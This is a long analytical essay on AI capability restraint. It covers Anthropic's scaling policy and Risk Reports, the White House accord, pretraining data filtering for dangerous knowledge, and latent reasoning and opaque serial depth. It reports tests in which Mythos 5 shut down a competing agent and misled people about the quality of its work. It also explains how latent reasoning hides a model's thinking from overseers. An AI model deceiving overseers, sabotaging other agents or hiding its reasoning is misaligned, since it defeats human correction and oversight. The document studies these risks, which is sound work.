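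Anthropic replaced the broader promise with new reporting duties. Its Risk Reports must discuss the overall danger even when its own models add little to it. It also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals and publicly grades its progress on them. In February 2026, it set a goal of building an internal method for finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters. The method had to match or beat everything its outside testers could find. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early. Such goals produce real safety work, but Anthropic doesn't have to stop anything if it misses one.

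### Whether the promise gave way as it began to bind

Critics say that Anthropic loosened its promises whenever they were about to become burdensome, starting before Version 3. In 2023 the company promised to define ASL-4, with tests for early warning signs, by the time it reached ASL-3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed under ASL-3 protections, because tests suggested that the model might help novices make biological weapons. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found that the detailed warning-sign tests for ASL-4 were still missing. An Anthropic spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to the October 2024 revision. But the main version history did not mention that Anthropic had dropped the promise. Readers could find this only in a linked document that marked up the changes.

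Anthropic also narrowed its security standard eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, which made the change look convenient. On 14 May 2025, it stopped requiring ASL-3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee intent on stealing a model. It argued that the danger from biological weapons came mainly from many users gaining unguarded access, which was more likely to happen through a flaw in the filters than through theft. The argument is reasonable, but anyone who stole the model could remove its filters and publish it.

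The same thing happened with automated research. Less than three weeks before Version 3.0, Anthropic disclosed in the safety documentation for Claude Opus 4.6 that the model had reached the top of most of the company's automated tests for this ability, so the tests could no longer show that a model was safely below the threshold. Anthropic could have built harder tests, assumed that the model had crossed the threshold, or changed the rule. It changed the rule, but kept the threshold and continued to assess models against it.

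Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider any such promise by an AI developer worthless. In a second commentary, on the details of the policy, he reads the new text as a plan of action and advises readers not to treat it as a set of commitments. He also cites Peter Wildeford's view that if Anthropic failed to follow its own recommendations for the industry while it was in the lead, that would be a sign that its experiment in voluntary self-governance had largely failed.

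Anthropic's defenders can point to its actions as well as its written policy. The ASL-3 protections took effect with Claude Opus 4, so the policy did make the company build safeguards by a deadline. When Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, listed Version 3 among his complaints about the company in 2026, Amodei replied by listing sacrifices it had made, including filtering biological questions very aggressively, delaying the Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agrees that these were large sacrifices.

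The critics are largely right about the pause itself. Anthropic already had competitors in 2023, and no federal law restrained them then either. It made an exception for a rogue state on the verge of causing a catastrophe but none for commercial rivals, so it evidently meant the promise to survive ordinary competition. By 2026, keeping the promise would have required a much greater sacrifice and been less likely to persuade others to follow. These are understandable reasons to regret a promise, but one that lasts only until it becomes hard to keep gives the public little protection. Anthropic did announce this change, which it had not done when its understanding about Claude 3 lapsed, and it gave people who had relied on the promise a chance to respond.

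The law may eventually make written promises harder to abandon. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Anthropic uses a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, for this purpose and treats its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. Calvin objects that the compliance document contains no binding rules on how Anthropic uses models internally. If so, the law is weakest on internal use, which matters most for recursive self-improvement.

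### A threshold comes near

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, was the first major test of the new approach. It covered Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2. The company raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* (2026) describes some of the evidence. When Anthropic placed several Claude agents in a shared workspace to compete for resources, Mythos 5 shut down a competing agent. In other tests it misled people about the quality of its work. Anthropic designed these tests to bring out bad behaviour, so they don't show how often it occurs in normal use.

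In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that part of the report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but thought this was mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. If they are right, the main protection weakens as models become more capable, which is an argument for capability restraint.

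Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions after hearing the company's comments. A critical review published under these terms is more credible than a favourable one because the company could have blocked it.

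On 5 November METR addressed automated research. In the public Risk Report, Anthropic had said that early indicators pointed to a less than twofold acceleration. METR, which had seen the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's own figures, according to Zinner. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early-warning threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at both organisations, leaned towards thinking it had not.

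The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty. In a broader study published the same day, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who concluded from the study that Anthropic had already reached its threshold. With a range that wide, a careful company could justify an estimate above or below two, and a rule that required a halt at exactly two would give it a strong reason to choose the lower estimate.

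In the prospectus for its share offering, filed on 26 October 2026, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. In an amendment on 2 November, it added that this had happened before and that it "may imminently meet" its definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. In another amendment on 10 November, it said it had met that threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The day before, it had said in the safety documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model probably did not meet it. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the safety documentation was about a single model and the amendment was about where the research is heading.

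The disclosure counts in Anthropic's favour, since the company wrote the definition, had narrowed it in July, and could have argued that its current models did not meet it. But Anthropic did not say which future models it meant, how much they would speed up progress, or when. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes McCandlish, who had promised on 5 November to report within weeks on where the company stood against its policy. Investors got the answer five days later, and Zinner found no separate announcement to the public. The duty to inform shareholders seems to have led to disclosure sooner than the scaling policy did.

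An OpenAI employee, writing in a personal capacity in the newsletter Hyperdimensional (2026), thinks the threshold deserves less alarm. The employee separates "weak recursion", in which a technology helps people make better versions of it, from "strong recursion", in which it plans and builds its successor by itself. Metalworkers who used iron tools to make more iron were practicing weak recursion. The employee sees ample evidence of the weak kind at Anthropic and almost none of the strong kind. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, and people probably still do much of the specifying. The employee adds that companies have greatly increased the computing power that runs their AI researchers, so some of the acceleration may come from spending.

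This is a fair warning against treating the doubling as proof of runaway self-improvement. But the case for restraint depends on how much time people have to check each step, and a doubling shortens that time whether humans or machines direct the work. If safety researchers used to have a year between levels of capability, they now have six months. The point about spending also shows a gap in Anthropic's definition, which counts automation towards the threshold but excludes growth in computing power, even though a company that buys chips to run thousands of AI researchers is doing both.

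Meeting the threshold did not require Anthropic to pause, and the company said it was evaluating the implications. It had finished its work on finding flaws in its filters, one of the safeguards it had planned for this point. Its promise to delay while in the lead applied only if there was clear evidence that no competitor was close, and OpenAI's models were level with Anthropic's that month. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the October prospectus as ruling out any slowdown that rivals don't share, because Anthropic told investors it would lose to them if it didn't use AI to speed up its own research. Five weeks later, however, the company announced the delay to its next pretraining run. Amodei attributed the delay to higher safety and security standards, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

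### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" with six technology executives: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Elon Musk, whose company xAI had become part of SpaceX. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. He called the accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

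The companies agreed to four layers of control, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. They would monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, including for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and make sure that the models did not break into other systems. An internal team would check that these controls worked, and an independent outside auditor would also assess them. An independent committee of each company's board would receive the reports and make sure that the company fixed any problems. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards.

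Outside auditors and board committees could make it harder for a company to ignore its own scaling policy. But the accord has no penalties and doesn't settle who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). Trump compared the accord to a constitution, while House Speaker Mike Johnson called it a statement of principles. Mark Warner, the Senate Intelligence Committee's vice chairman, complained that Trump was not taking the dangers of AI seriously. Musk called the arrangement "grading each other's homework", which he considered better than companies grading only their own, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026).

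The accord is weaker on stopping development than the promise many of the same companies made in Seoul two years earlier. It sets no capability threshold and does not commit companies to refrain from developing a model if safeguards fail. It does allow that its measures could become law. Amodei said after the meeting that the technology had "very real risks" and that how to address them was "still under discussion".

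## Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model

A developer worried about a single subject, such as biological weapons, can try to make a model worse at that subject while keeping its other capabilities, rather than pausing work on the whole model. This is the narrowest form of capability restraint. The main technique is pretraining data filtering, which means removing text about the subject before training begins.

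Most other safeguards come after a model has acquired dangerous knowledge. Developers train the model to refuse dangerous requests, screen its conversations with a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories), or try to erase the knowledge (unlearning). Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, conclude from earlier research that a capability is extremely hard to remove once a base model has it. This difficulty matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download a copy and alter it.

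### How a filter works

The developer first decides which subject to remove and collects examples of it. Nobody can read hundreds of millions of training documents, so software scores each one. The cheapest method is a list of keywords. Asking a large language model about every document costs too much, so developers often train a small classifier on labelled examples. They choose a threshold and remove every document that scores above it. A lower threshold catches more dangerous text but also removes more harmless text.

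To measure the effect, researchers train two models from scratch on the same amount of text, one using the original data and the other using the filtered data. They test dangerous knowledge indirectly, usually with WMDP, a public set of multiple-choice questions that experts wrote about harmless topics close to weapons work. Each question has four possible answers, so a model that knows nothing should score 25%. They test ordinary ability with general exams and tests of common sense or programming. Tests in related subjects such as college biology are the most revealing, because an overly broad filter lowers those scores the most.

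However, multiple-choice scores can mislead. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the WMDP biology questions. They therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also built a second test in which the model rates each answer separately and can't compare them.

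### What the experiments found

O'Brien and colleagues, most of them at the nonprofit EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute, used a language model to draw up keywords from 24,453 scientific documents on worrying areas of biology. Their filter flagged any training document containing at least two of the keywords, or 8.42% of the pretraining documents. The strictest version removed every flagged document. In a milder version, a classifier checked the documents flagged in the last stage of training and restored the harmless ones, which cut the share removed at that stage from 9.36% to 4.96%.

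The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters. The model trained on unfiltered data scored just over 50% on the standard biology test. The filtered models did no better than chance on a version of the test in which the model rates each answer separately, and they showed no overall loss in subjects outside biology. Filtering withstood more than ten times as much deliberate tampering as the best methods applied after training, and later training on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge. Teaching models false facts about dangerous biology didn't help and often raised their scores, perhaps because the invented documents made them familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

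In the same month, August 2025, Anthropic published a study on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). Chen, Tucker and colleagues compared six ways to flag documents and chose a small classifier trained on labelled examples. At their preferred threshold, the filter lowered a medium-sized model's WMDP score from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss on ordinary tests. Anthropic describes this as a 33% reduction because the score fell from 8.7 to 5.8 points above chance, which means two-thirds of the measured knowledge remained.

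That effect is much weaker than the one in *Deep Ignorance*, probably in part because the two teams had different priorities. Chen and colleagues looked for a threshold that spared ordinary chemistry and biology, while O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed too much. Anthropic's unfiltered model also knew less to begin with. In Anthropic's study, a prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best at spotting harmful documents in a trial, but when the researchers added it as a second check on real training data, the resulting model's weapons score rose slightly. The real documents may have been too different from the trial ones, which Claude had written.

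Filters have become more precise since then. Rathi and Radford removed individual tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes, and kept the rest of each document. Their models were too small to have dangerous skills, so they filtered out medical knowledge as a stand-in. Their largest token-filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was only as good at medicine as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the computation. Removing whole documents was equivalent to training with about 30 times less computation. These are losses of nearly 13 and about five doublings of effective compute, respectively. At the pace of algorithmic progress that Ho and colleagues estimated, 13 doublings would take almost five years. The token-filtered model scored around chance on two medical exams, slightly worse in biology and no worse in other sciences.

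After the same refusal training, the token-filtered model refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered one and still answered ordinary requests. This runs against some researchers' fear that a model ignorant of a subject couldn't learn to refuse questions about it. The model trained with whole documents removed did worse, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

Filtering also had a larger effect on larger models, because the unfiltered models improved faster with size. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, saw the same pattern in models that predict the properties of proteins. They trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. As the models grew, the filtered ones improved only 36% as much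 as the unfiltered ones at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins.

However, Maiwald and colleagues restored almost all the lost performance with modest effort, and concluded that filtering alone is not a robust safeguard. Restoring it was harder in larger models, so the removal might last longer in models that are much larger still. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to make removal last longer by alternating ordinary training on filtered data with steps that push the model away from the unwanted knowledge. In a one-billion-parameter model, this made medical knowledge more than 20 times as hard to restore as filtering alone did.

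Nobody has published a comparable experiment on a frontier model, and filtering may be less effective in larger models. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) warn in *Beyond Data Filtering* that larger models learn more from each example, so even a small amount of harmful text that a filter misses could be enough to teach them the dangerous knowledge. Rathi and Radford found that a stricter threshold can make up for a poor classifier, but they showed this only in models far smaller than commercial ones.

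### What developers did in released models

In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models, called gpt-oss. The *gpt-oss* model card says that OpenAI filtered harmful content out of the pretraining data, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", with filters it had already used for GPT-4o. A companion paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), adds that OpenAI also roughly halved the amount of text it used from several biology datasets. The safety motive is plausible, since OpenAI could not recall the models after release. But OpenAI did not say how much text the filters removed or how much ability the models lost.

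Other developers are similarly vague. O'Brien and colleagues found several that mentioned filtering, but none that explained precisely what it had removed or how it had checked the result. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a co-author, said of the large companies: "They could absolutely do this, and who knows if they do it" (Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025)). Developers of biological models have been more specific. According to Maiwald and colleagues, the DNA model Evo 2 was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and the protein model ESM3-open was trained without many viral proteins.

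Anthropic tried to hold back a different skill, breaking into computer systems, in Claude Opus 4.7, which it released in April 2026 while keeping the more capable Claude Mythos Preview restricted. Its announcement, *Claude Opus 4.7*, says that during training "we experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities", which means lowering the model's cyber skills relative to its others. It doesn't describe the method, give a figure for the effect or say whether the experiment worked. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Mowshowitz summarises the model's safety documentation as showing cyber ability similar to that of its predecessor, Opus 4.6, even though the new model was more capable overall. A modest reduction could explain this, but so could a training run that included little security work.

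Anthropic also added automatic blocks on high-risk requests to Opus 4.7 and invited security professionals to apply for access to do legitimate work such as testing networks. That access would be of little use if training had removed the skill, so Anthropic evidently expected the model to retain much of it.

Anthropic described a milder measure for the next two Opus models. In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, it said it had "intentionally avoided training Opus 5 on cyber tasks", as it had with Opus 4.8. Avoiding this training is different from removing the skill. Opus 5, released in July 2026, still did better on security tests than Opus 4.8, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model attributes to general gains in capability. Opus 5 came close to the company's Mythos 5 at finding weaknesses in software but stayed well behind at turning them into attacks, so the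 measure may have limited this more dangerous ability. But Mythos 5 is a different model, and measuring the effect would require comparing Opus 5 with a version of it trained on security tasks.

Anthropic also gained commercially from the choice. Because Opus 5 was less dangerous, the company could loosen its filters, which it expected to intervene about 85% less often than those on Claude Fable 5, its most capable generally available model, according to SecurityWeek. Willison hoped that leaving out the training would also keep the American government from shutting the model down. Anthropic did not apply the same limit to its top models. In the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it later described the two as having the strongest cyber capabilities of any model it had released.

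### Knowledge that doctors and defenders need

A vaccine researcher and someone planning an attack may need the same virology. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the leading American developers, says that removing all such material would severely degrade models for science, medicine and security. Refusals already hinder security staff. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, complained that commercial models had blocked legitimate work during a security incident, "because analyzing an attack looks a lot like preparing one" (Fortune's *Anthropic debuts Claude Opus 5* (2026)). A developer can lift refusals for a customer it trusts, but that doesn't help if it left the knowledge out during training.

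*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called GRAM, which adds a separate group of artificial neurons to the network for each sensitive subject. Training on virology, for example, changes only the virology group. The developer can later delete that group from the public version of the model and keep it in a version for a vetted laboratory. With four subjects, one training run yields 16 possible versions. In models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, deleting a group worked about as well as filtering that subject out of the training data. Anthropic says in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* that it has not used GRAM in any production model and isn't sure it ever will.

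A company that filters dangerous knowledge out of its training data also lacks that knowledge in its own copy of the model, unless it trains a second one. With GRAM, the company would keep the full version and withhold part of it from customers, so it would restrain its own capability no more than if it kept a finished model from the public.

### Facts, skills and reasoning

A model can also look up what it never learned, and search tools are now a standard part of AI products. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models answered well when given the relevant information. They note that a person could read an easily found source without the model's help, so the extra danger may be small. But a model that reasons well can explain a difficult source to a novice. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien worries that companies treat filtering as a robust solution, and says it "won't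 hold up as model capabilities improve".

Filtering seems to work better on specific facts than on general habits. In the protein experiments, the models did worse mostly on the virus families that the researchers had left out, which suggests that they could not easily work out the missing knowledge from other proteins. But O'Brien and colleagues reviewed studies in which developers removed abusive text, and found that the models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour. They suggest that such behaviour doesn't depend on precise knowledge from a small set of documents, so removing documents doesn't prevent it.

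Hacking requires programming and patient reasoning as well as facts, and developers want to improve those skills. Opus 5, for example, became better at finding security weaknesses without any training aimed at that. The Frontier Model Forum warns that dangerous abilities can emerge from combinations of harmless material, and Anthropic acknowledges that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate. AI research is an extreme case. To hold back that ability, a developer would have to leave out much of what a model learns about programming, mathematics and experimental reasoning, and would lose most of what its customers pay for. Filtering therefore offers little protection against recursive self-improvement.

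### Why this kind of restraint is common

Filtering takes little computation. The classifier in *Deep Ignorance* used 0.83% of the computation that went into training the model. If better algorithms double effective compute every 4.6 months, a developer makes up that loss in less than two days. The filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 chips, which would cost around $11,500 at the rental price Maiwald and colleagues assume. A large company has a much bigger corpus to filter, but it also spends far more on training.

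The commercial loss is small too. Few paying customers need the details of dangerous pathogens, and a rival that keeps such text in its training data gets a model that is almost no better at programming or office work. Even when competing closely, developers have little reason to drop a precaution that takes two days, and they can adopt it without waiting for an agreement or a law.

For the same reason, filtering is weak evidence of what a company would do if restraint were expensive. A developer that cared only about its reputation would also filter out weapons data. Anthropic's treatment of cyber skills is a better test because these skills overlap with programming, one of its main sources of revenue. Anthropic reported an experiment of unknown effect on one model, avoided training the next two directly in cyber skills, and kept building stronger cyber abilities into its most capable line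 of models.

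## Latent reasoning: more performance, less readable thought

A model that uses latent reasoning does part of its reasoning in internal numbers, often nicknamed "neuralese", instead of writing it out. The method may help with any problem that takes many steps, so a developer that forgoes it could give up much more performance than one that leaves weapons data out of a model. Leaving out that data barely affects the skills that most customers pay for. Latent reasoning is the method that safety researchers most often say developers should forgo, because overseers can't read the numbers as they can a written chain of thought.

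### Why models write their reasoning down

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a vector, a list of thousands of numbers, and passes the vector through a stack of layers. Each layer adjusts the vector, partly by drawing on the vectors of earlier tokens. The model uses the last layer's vector to calculate a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and picks one. It then runs the stack again for the next token. Leading models probably have around 100 layers, according to the blog Astral Codex Ten, so a model gets about 100 steps of processing per token, however hard the question is.

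The model stores what it computed for earlier tokens, but this doesn't get it past the limit. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) explain in *Full-bandwidth Transformer* that each layer can use only what lower layers produced for those tokens. A conclusion the model reaches at layer 60 is available to layer 61 when it processes the next token, but never to layer 1. Each step in a line of thought therefore has to happen at a higher layer than the one before, so the number of layers limits the number of steps.

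Writing avoids this limit because each written token is fed back into the model and passes through every layer. A model with 100 layers that writes 1,000 tokens can perform up to 100,000 layer steps in sequence. Some problems seem to need long sequences. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) points to certain planning problems that, under widely believed conjectures, no shallow computation can solve, even with a vast number of parallel operations.

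However, a token carries very little information. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, so each token carries at most 16 bits. Each of the model's vectors holds 5,280 numbers, which at 16 bits per number gives it room for 5,280 times as much information as a token. The real gap is smaller, because the model can't fill all that room with distinct ideas. Still, when the model picks a token, it drops most of what the top vector held, including alternatives that scored almost as high. It must then use more tokens to write them out, or work them out again.

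### Feeding vectors back and repeating layers

*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) describes Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", a method built at Meta. After reading a question, the model enters a latent mode, in which it feeds the vector from its top layer back into the bottom layer as its next input instead of turning it into a token. After a set number of rounds, it returns to writing and gives its answer.

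Nobody has examples of good vectors for a model to imitate, so Hao and colleagues first trained the model on complete written solutions, then replaced the first step with vectors, then the first two, and so on. They scored the model only on the remaining text, so it could put whatever helped into the vectors. It learned to keep several options open at once, whereas a written chain of thought would have had to name one branch and follow it. In one logic puzzle, the model gave its highest probability, 0.33, to one branch after the first round, then gave 0.87 to a continuation of a different branch.

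Recurrent depth keeps the tokens but repeats some of the model's layers before producing each one. In an example from Astral Codex Ten, a four-layer model runs layers 2 and 3 three times, so the order is 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4. The model does eight layers of processing with only four layers stored. In general, a model with *L* layers that runs *m* of them *r* times has a depth of *L* + (*r* − 1)*m*, which here is 4 + 2 × 2 = 8.

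Geiping and colleagues built a model with two layers that take in the text, four that loop and two that produce the next token. With 32 loops, those eight stored layers give a depth of 132 layers. Users can change the number of loops after training, so they can use more computation on harder problems. On a test of common sense, the model came close to its best score after eight loops, while on mathematics it kept improving with more loops.

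A looped model writes as many words as an ordinary one but does more hidden processing between them. Coconut writes nothing during its latent rounds. Wang and colleagues' model writes an ordinary token at every step and also feeds the top vector back in alongside it. An overseer sees normal-looking text, but part of the reasoning can happen outside that text. *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026) lets more information pass between tokens this way by also giving layers access to the outputs of individual parts of the stack at the previous token.

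### Opaque serial depth

Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind define opaque serial depth to compare such designs. It is the length of the longest computation a model can do without an intermediate step that a person can read. "Serial" means that each step needs the result of the one before, so a million multiplications done side by side count as a single step.

Researchers disagree about what counts as a layer, so the definition breaks a network down into elementary operations, each on one or two numbers. Depth is the number of steps in the shallowest arrangement of reasonable size that computes the same result. Adding four numbers takes two steps, because two pairs can be added at the same time and then combined. A tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units and one output has a depth of nine. The first hidden layer takes two steps, for a multiplication and an activation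 function. The second takes four, for a multiplication, two rounds of addition and an activation function. The output takes three, for a multiplication and two rounds of addition.

Finding the shallowest arrangement for a real model is usually impossible, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate upper bounds. For Google's Gemma 3 family, these range from 4,490 for the 1-billion-parameter model to 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter model, so depth grows much more slowly than size. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 steps for the largest model.

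The result depends on what counts as readable. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) propose a rule that a developer can apply before training starts. Tokens count as readable if the model first learned them from human text or similar material, while vectors and newly invented symbols do not. Their organisation, the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, estimates the opaque serial depth of an ordinary transformer as the number of layers times (4 log₂ *D* + log₂ *T* + 17), where *D* is the length of the vectors, *T* is the length of the text, and both logarithms are rounded up.

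Take an imaginary model with 100 layers, vectors of 8,192 numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens. Each layer contributes 52 + 17 + 17 = 86 steps, and the designs compare as follows:

| Design | Layers run between readable tokens | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 100 | 8,600 |
| Middle 50 layers run twice | 150 | 12,900 |
| All layers run 32 times | 3,200 | 275,200 |
| Vectors fed back for 1,000 rounds | 100,000 | 8,600,000 |

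A model that may loop until it has an answer has no fixed depth, unlike one that loops only modestly. Astral Codex Ten points out that looping a few layers is no worse for oversight than adding more layers, which developers have done for years without complaint. Redwood Research accepts that a looped model can be as shallow as an ordinary one, for example if it runs 60 layers twice instead of having 120 separate layers. But it found no open model that reasons in words with a depth above 17,000, and it calculates that doubling depth through loops would equal years of ordinary growth.

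The design of Wang and colleagues is unusual because it raises opaque depth without adding depth overall. They stress that a model that writes *T* tokens through *L* layers can carry out a chain of about *T* × *L* steps with or without feeding vectors back. In an ordinary model such a chain has to pass through every written token, whereas feedback lets it avoid all of them, so the opaque depth rises from one pass through the layers to the whole text.

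Opaque serial depth measures how much hidden reasoning a design permits, not how much a model does. The figure can stay the same when reinforcement learning turns a chain of thought into gibberish or when a model is trained to skip written steps. Some high scores are also misleading. Redwood Research attributes the unusual depth of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro to a flaw in Redwood's own definition, which counts long sequences of trivial operations. It takes the extra depth of Moonshot's Kimi K3 more seriously, because that depth comes from a component that passes information from token to token. The measure is therefore much more useful for distinguishing very different designs than for choosing between two models of similar depth.

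### Gains in the early experiments

Hao and colleagues tested Coconut on GPT-2, which was already more than five years old. On school mathematics problems, Coconut got 34.1% right, compared with 42.9% for a written chain of thought and 16.5% for no reasoning. It produced about eight tokens or vectors per problem, while the written version needed 25. On ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles made for the study, Coconut scored 97.0% and written reasoning scored 77.5%.

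Almost all of the gain on ProsQA came from the step-by-step training schedule rather than from latent reasoning. When the researchers kept the schedule but left out the vectors, the model still scored 95.5%. The vectors mattered more in mathematics, where leaving them out cut the score to 21.6%.

Geiping and colleagues found that looping improved the performance of a larger model, with 3.5 billion parameters. For comparison, they trained a twin on the same data but ran its layers only once. After 180 billion tokens, the looped model solved 10.2% of school mathematics problems and the twin solved 2.2%. After 800 billion tokens, the looped model solved 42.1%, but it solved none when the researchers limited it to one loop.

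But the looped model took far more computation to train than its twin, about as much as an ordinary model with 32 billion parameters. OLMo 2, an ordinary model with 7 billion parameters, used roughly the same total computation because it trained on five times as many tokens, and it scored 66.2%. OLMo 2 had better data, so the comparison isn't entirely fair, but it gives no evidence that looping was the better use of the chips.

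Two other studies have similar limits. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) found that on simple reasoning tasks, adding depth by looping layers raised accuracy 1.19 times as much as adding the same depth with new layers. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) introduced Ouro, whose models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters matched others with up to 12 billion. But Ouro runs its whole stack of layers four times, so the larger model uses about as much computation per token as an ordinary model with 10.4 billion parameters, and the design saves more on parameter storage than on computation.

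### Gains when the budgets are equal

By 2026 researchers were holding computation constant when they compared looped models with ordinary ones. For *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026) trained 116 models of equal depth, some with distinct layers throughout and some that reused layers in loops. They found that running a block of layers *r* times is worth about *r*^0.46 distinct blocks. Four runs are therefore worth about 1.9 distinct blocks but use as much computation as four. A looped model with 410 million parameters and four runs performed like an ordinary model with 580 million, but took as much computation to train as one with a billion.

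The exponent rose to 0.65 when Schwethelm and colleagues gave the model several parallel channels between loops. It fell to 0.38 when they trained through only the last few loops, a common shortcut that Geiping and colleagues also used. Even at 0.65, distinct layers were more efficient than loops.

*SMELT* (2026), by researchers at Tsinghua University, ByteDance and elsewhere, reached a more favourable result. Schwethelm and colleagues had kept computation equal by giving the looped models fewer parameters, which leaves less room for knowledge. The *SMELT* team used a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a few of many small sub-networks. They could therefore shorten the vectors to offset the loops' extra computation, then add sub-networks to restore the lost parameters. In one model, they cut the vectors from 1,280 numbers to 1,056 and increased the number of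 sub-networks in each layer from 192 to 288. They also kept the memory needed for long texts about the same.

The best recipe ran the middle half of the layers twice. Running them three or four times did worse, because the vectors had to be even narrower. The team trained models with up to 54 billion parameters, of which about 1.6 billion were active for any token. Looping saved 6.8% to 10.0% of the training computation at a budget of 10²⁰ operations, and 14.7% to 18.0% at 10²¹. Looping helped most with programming.

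An 18% saving is equivalent to 1.22 times the effective compute. At the pace of algorithmic progress that Ho and colleagues estimated, a developer that gave up that saving would need about six weeks of other improvements to catch up, or about two weeks for the 6.8% saving.

Feeding vectors back may help more. Wang and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, trained models with a billion parameters to do this and compared them with ordinary models after training both to follow instructions. One feedback model, trained on 400 billion tokens, scored 68.1% on school mathematics with the feedback off and 70.7% with it on. Processing the question twice raised this to 73.1%. An ordinary model scored 68.4% after 400 billion tokens and 70.1% after a trillion.

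Training with feedback took 1.5 times as much computation per token, so the fair comparison is with an ordinary model trained on 600 billion tokens, which the researchers did not have. But their model beat the trillion-token model, which used two-thirds more computation, on three of four mathematics and programming tests. Another feedback model of the same size was trained on 200 billion tokens, using as much computation as an ordinary model needs for 256 billion. It roughly matched an ordinary model trained on 400 billion. Both comparisons suggest that feedback multiplies effective compute by about 1.6, equivalent to about three months of algorithmic progress.

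### Would it matter at the frontier?

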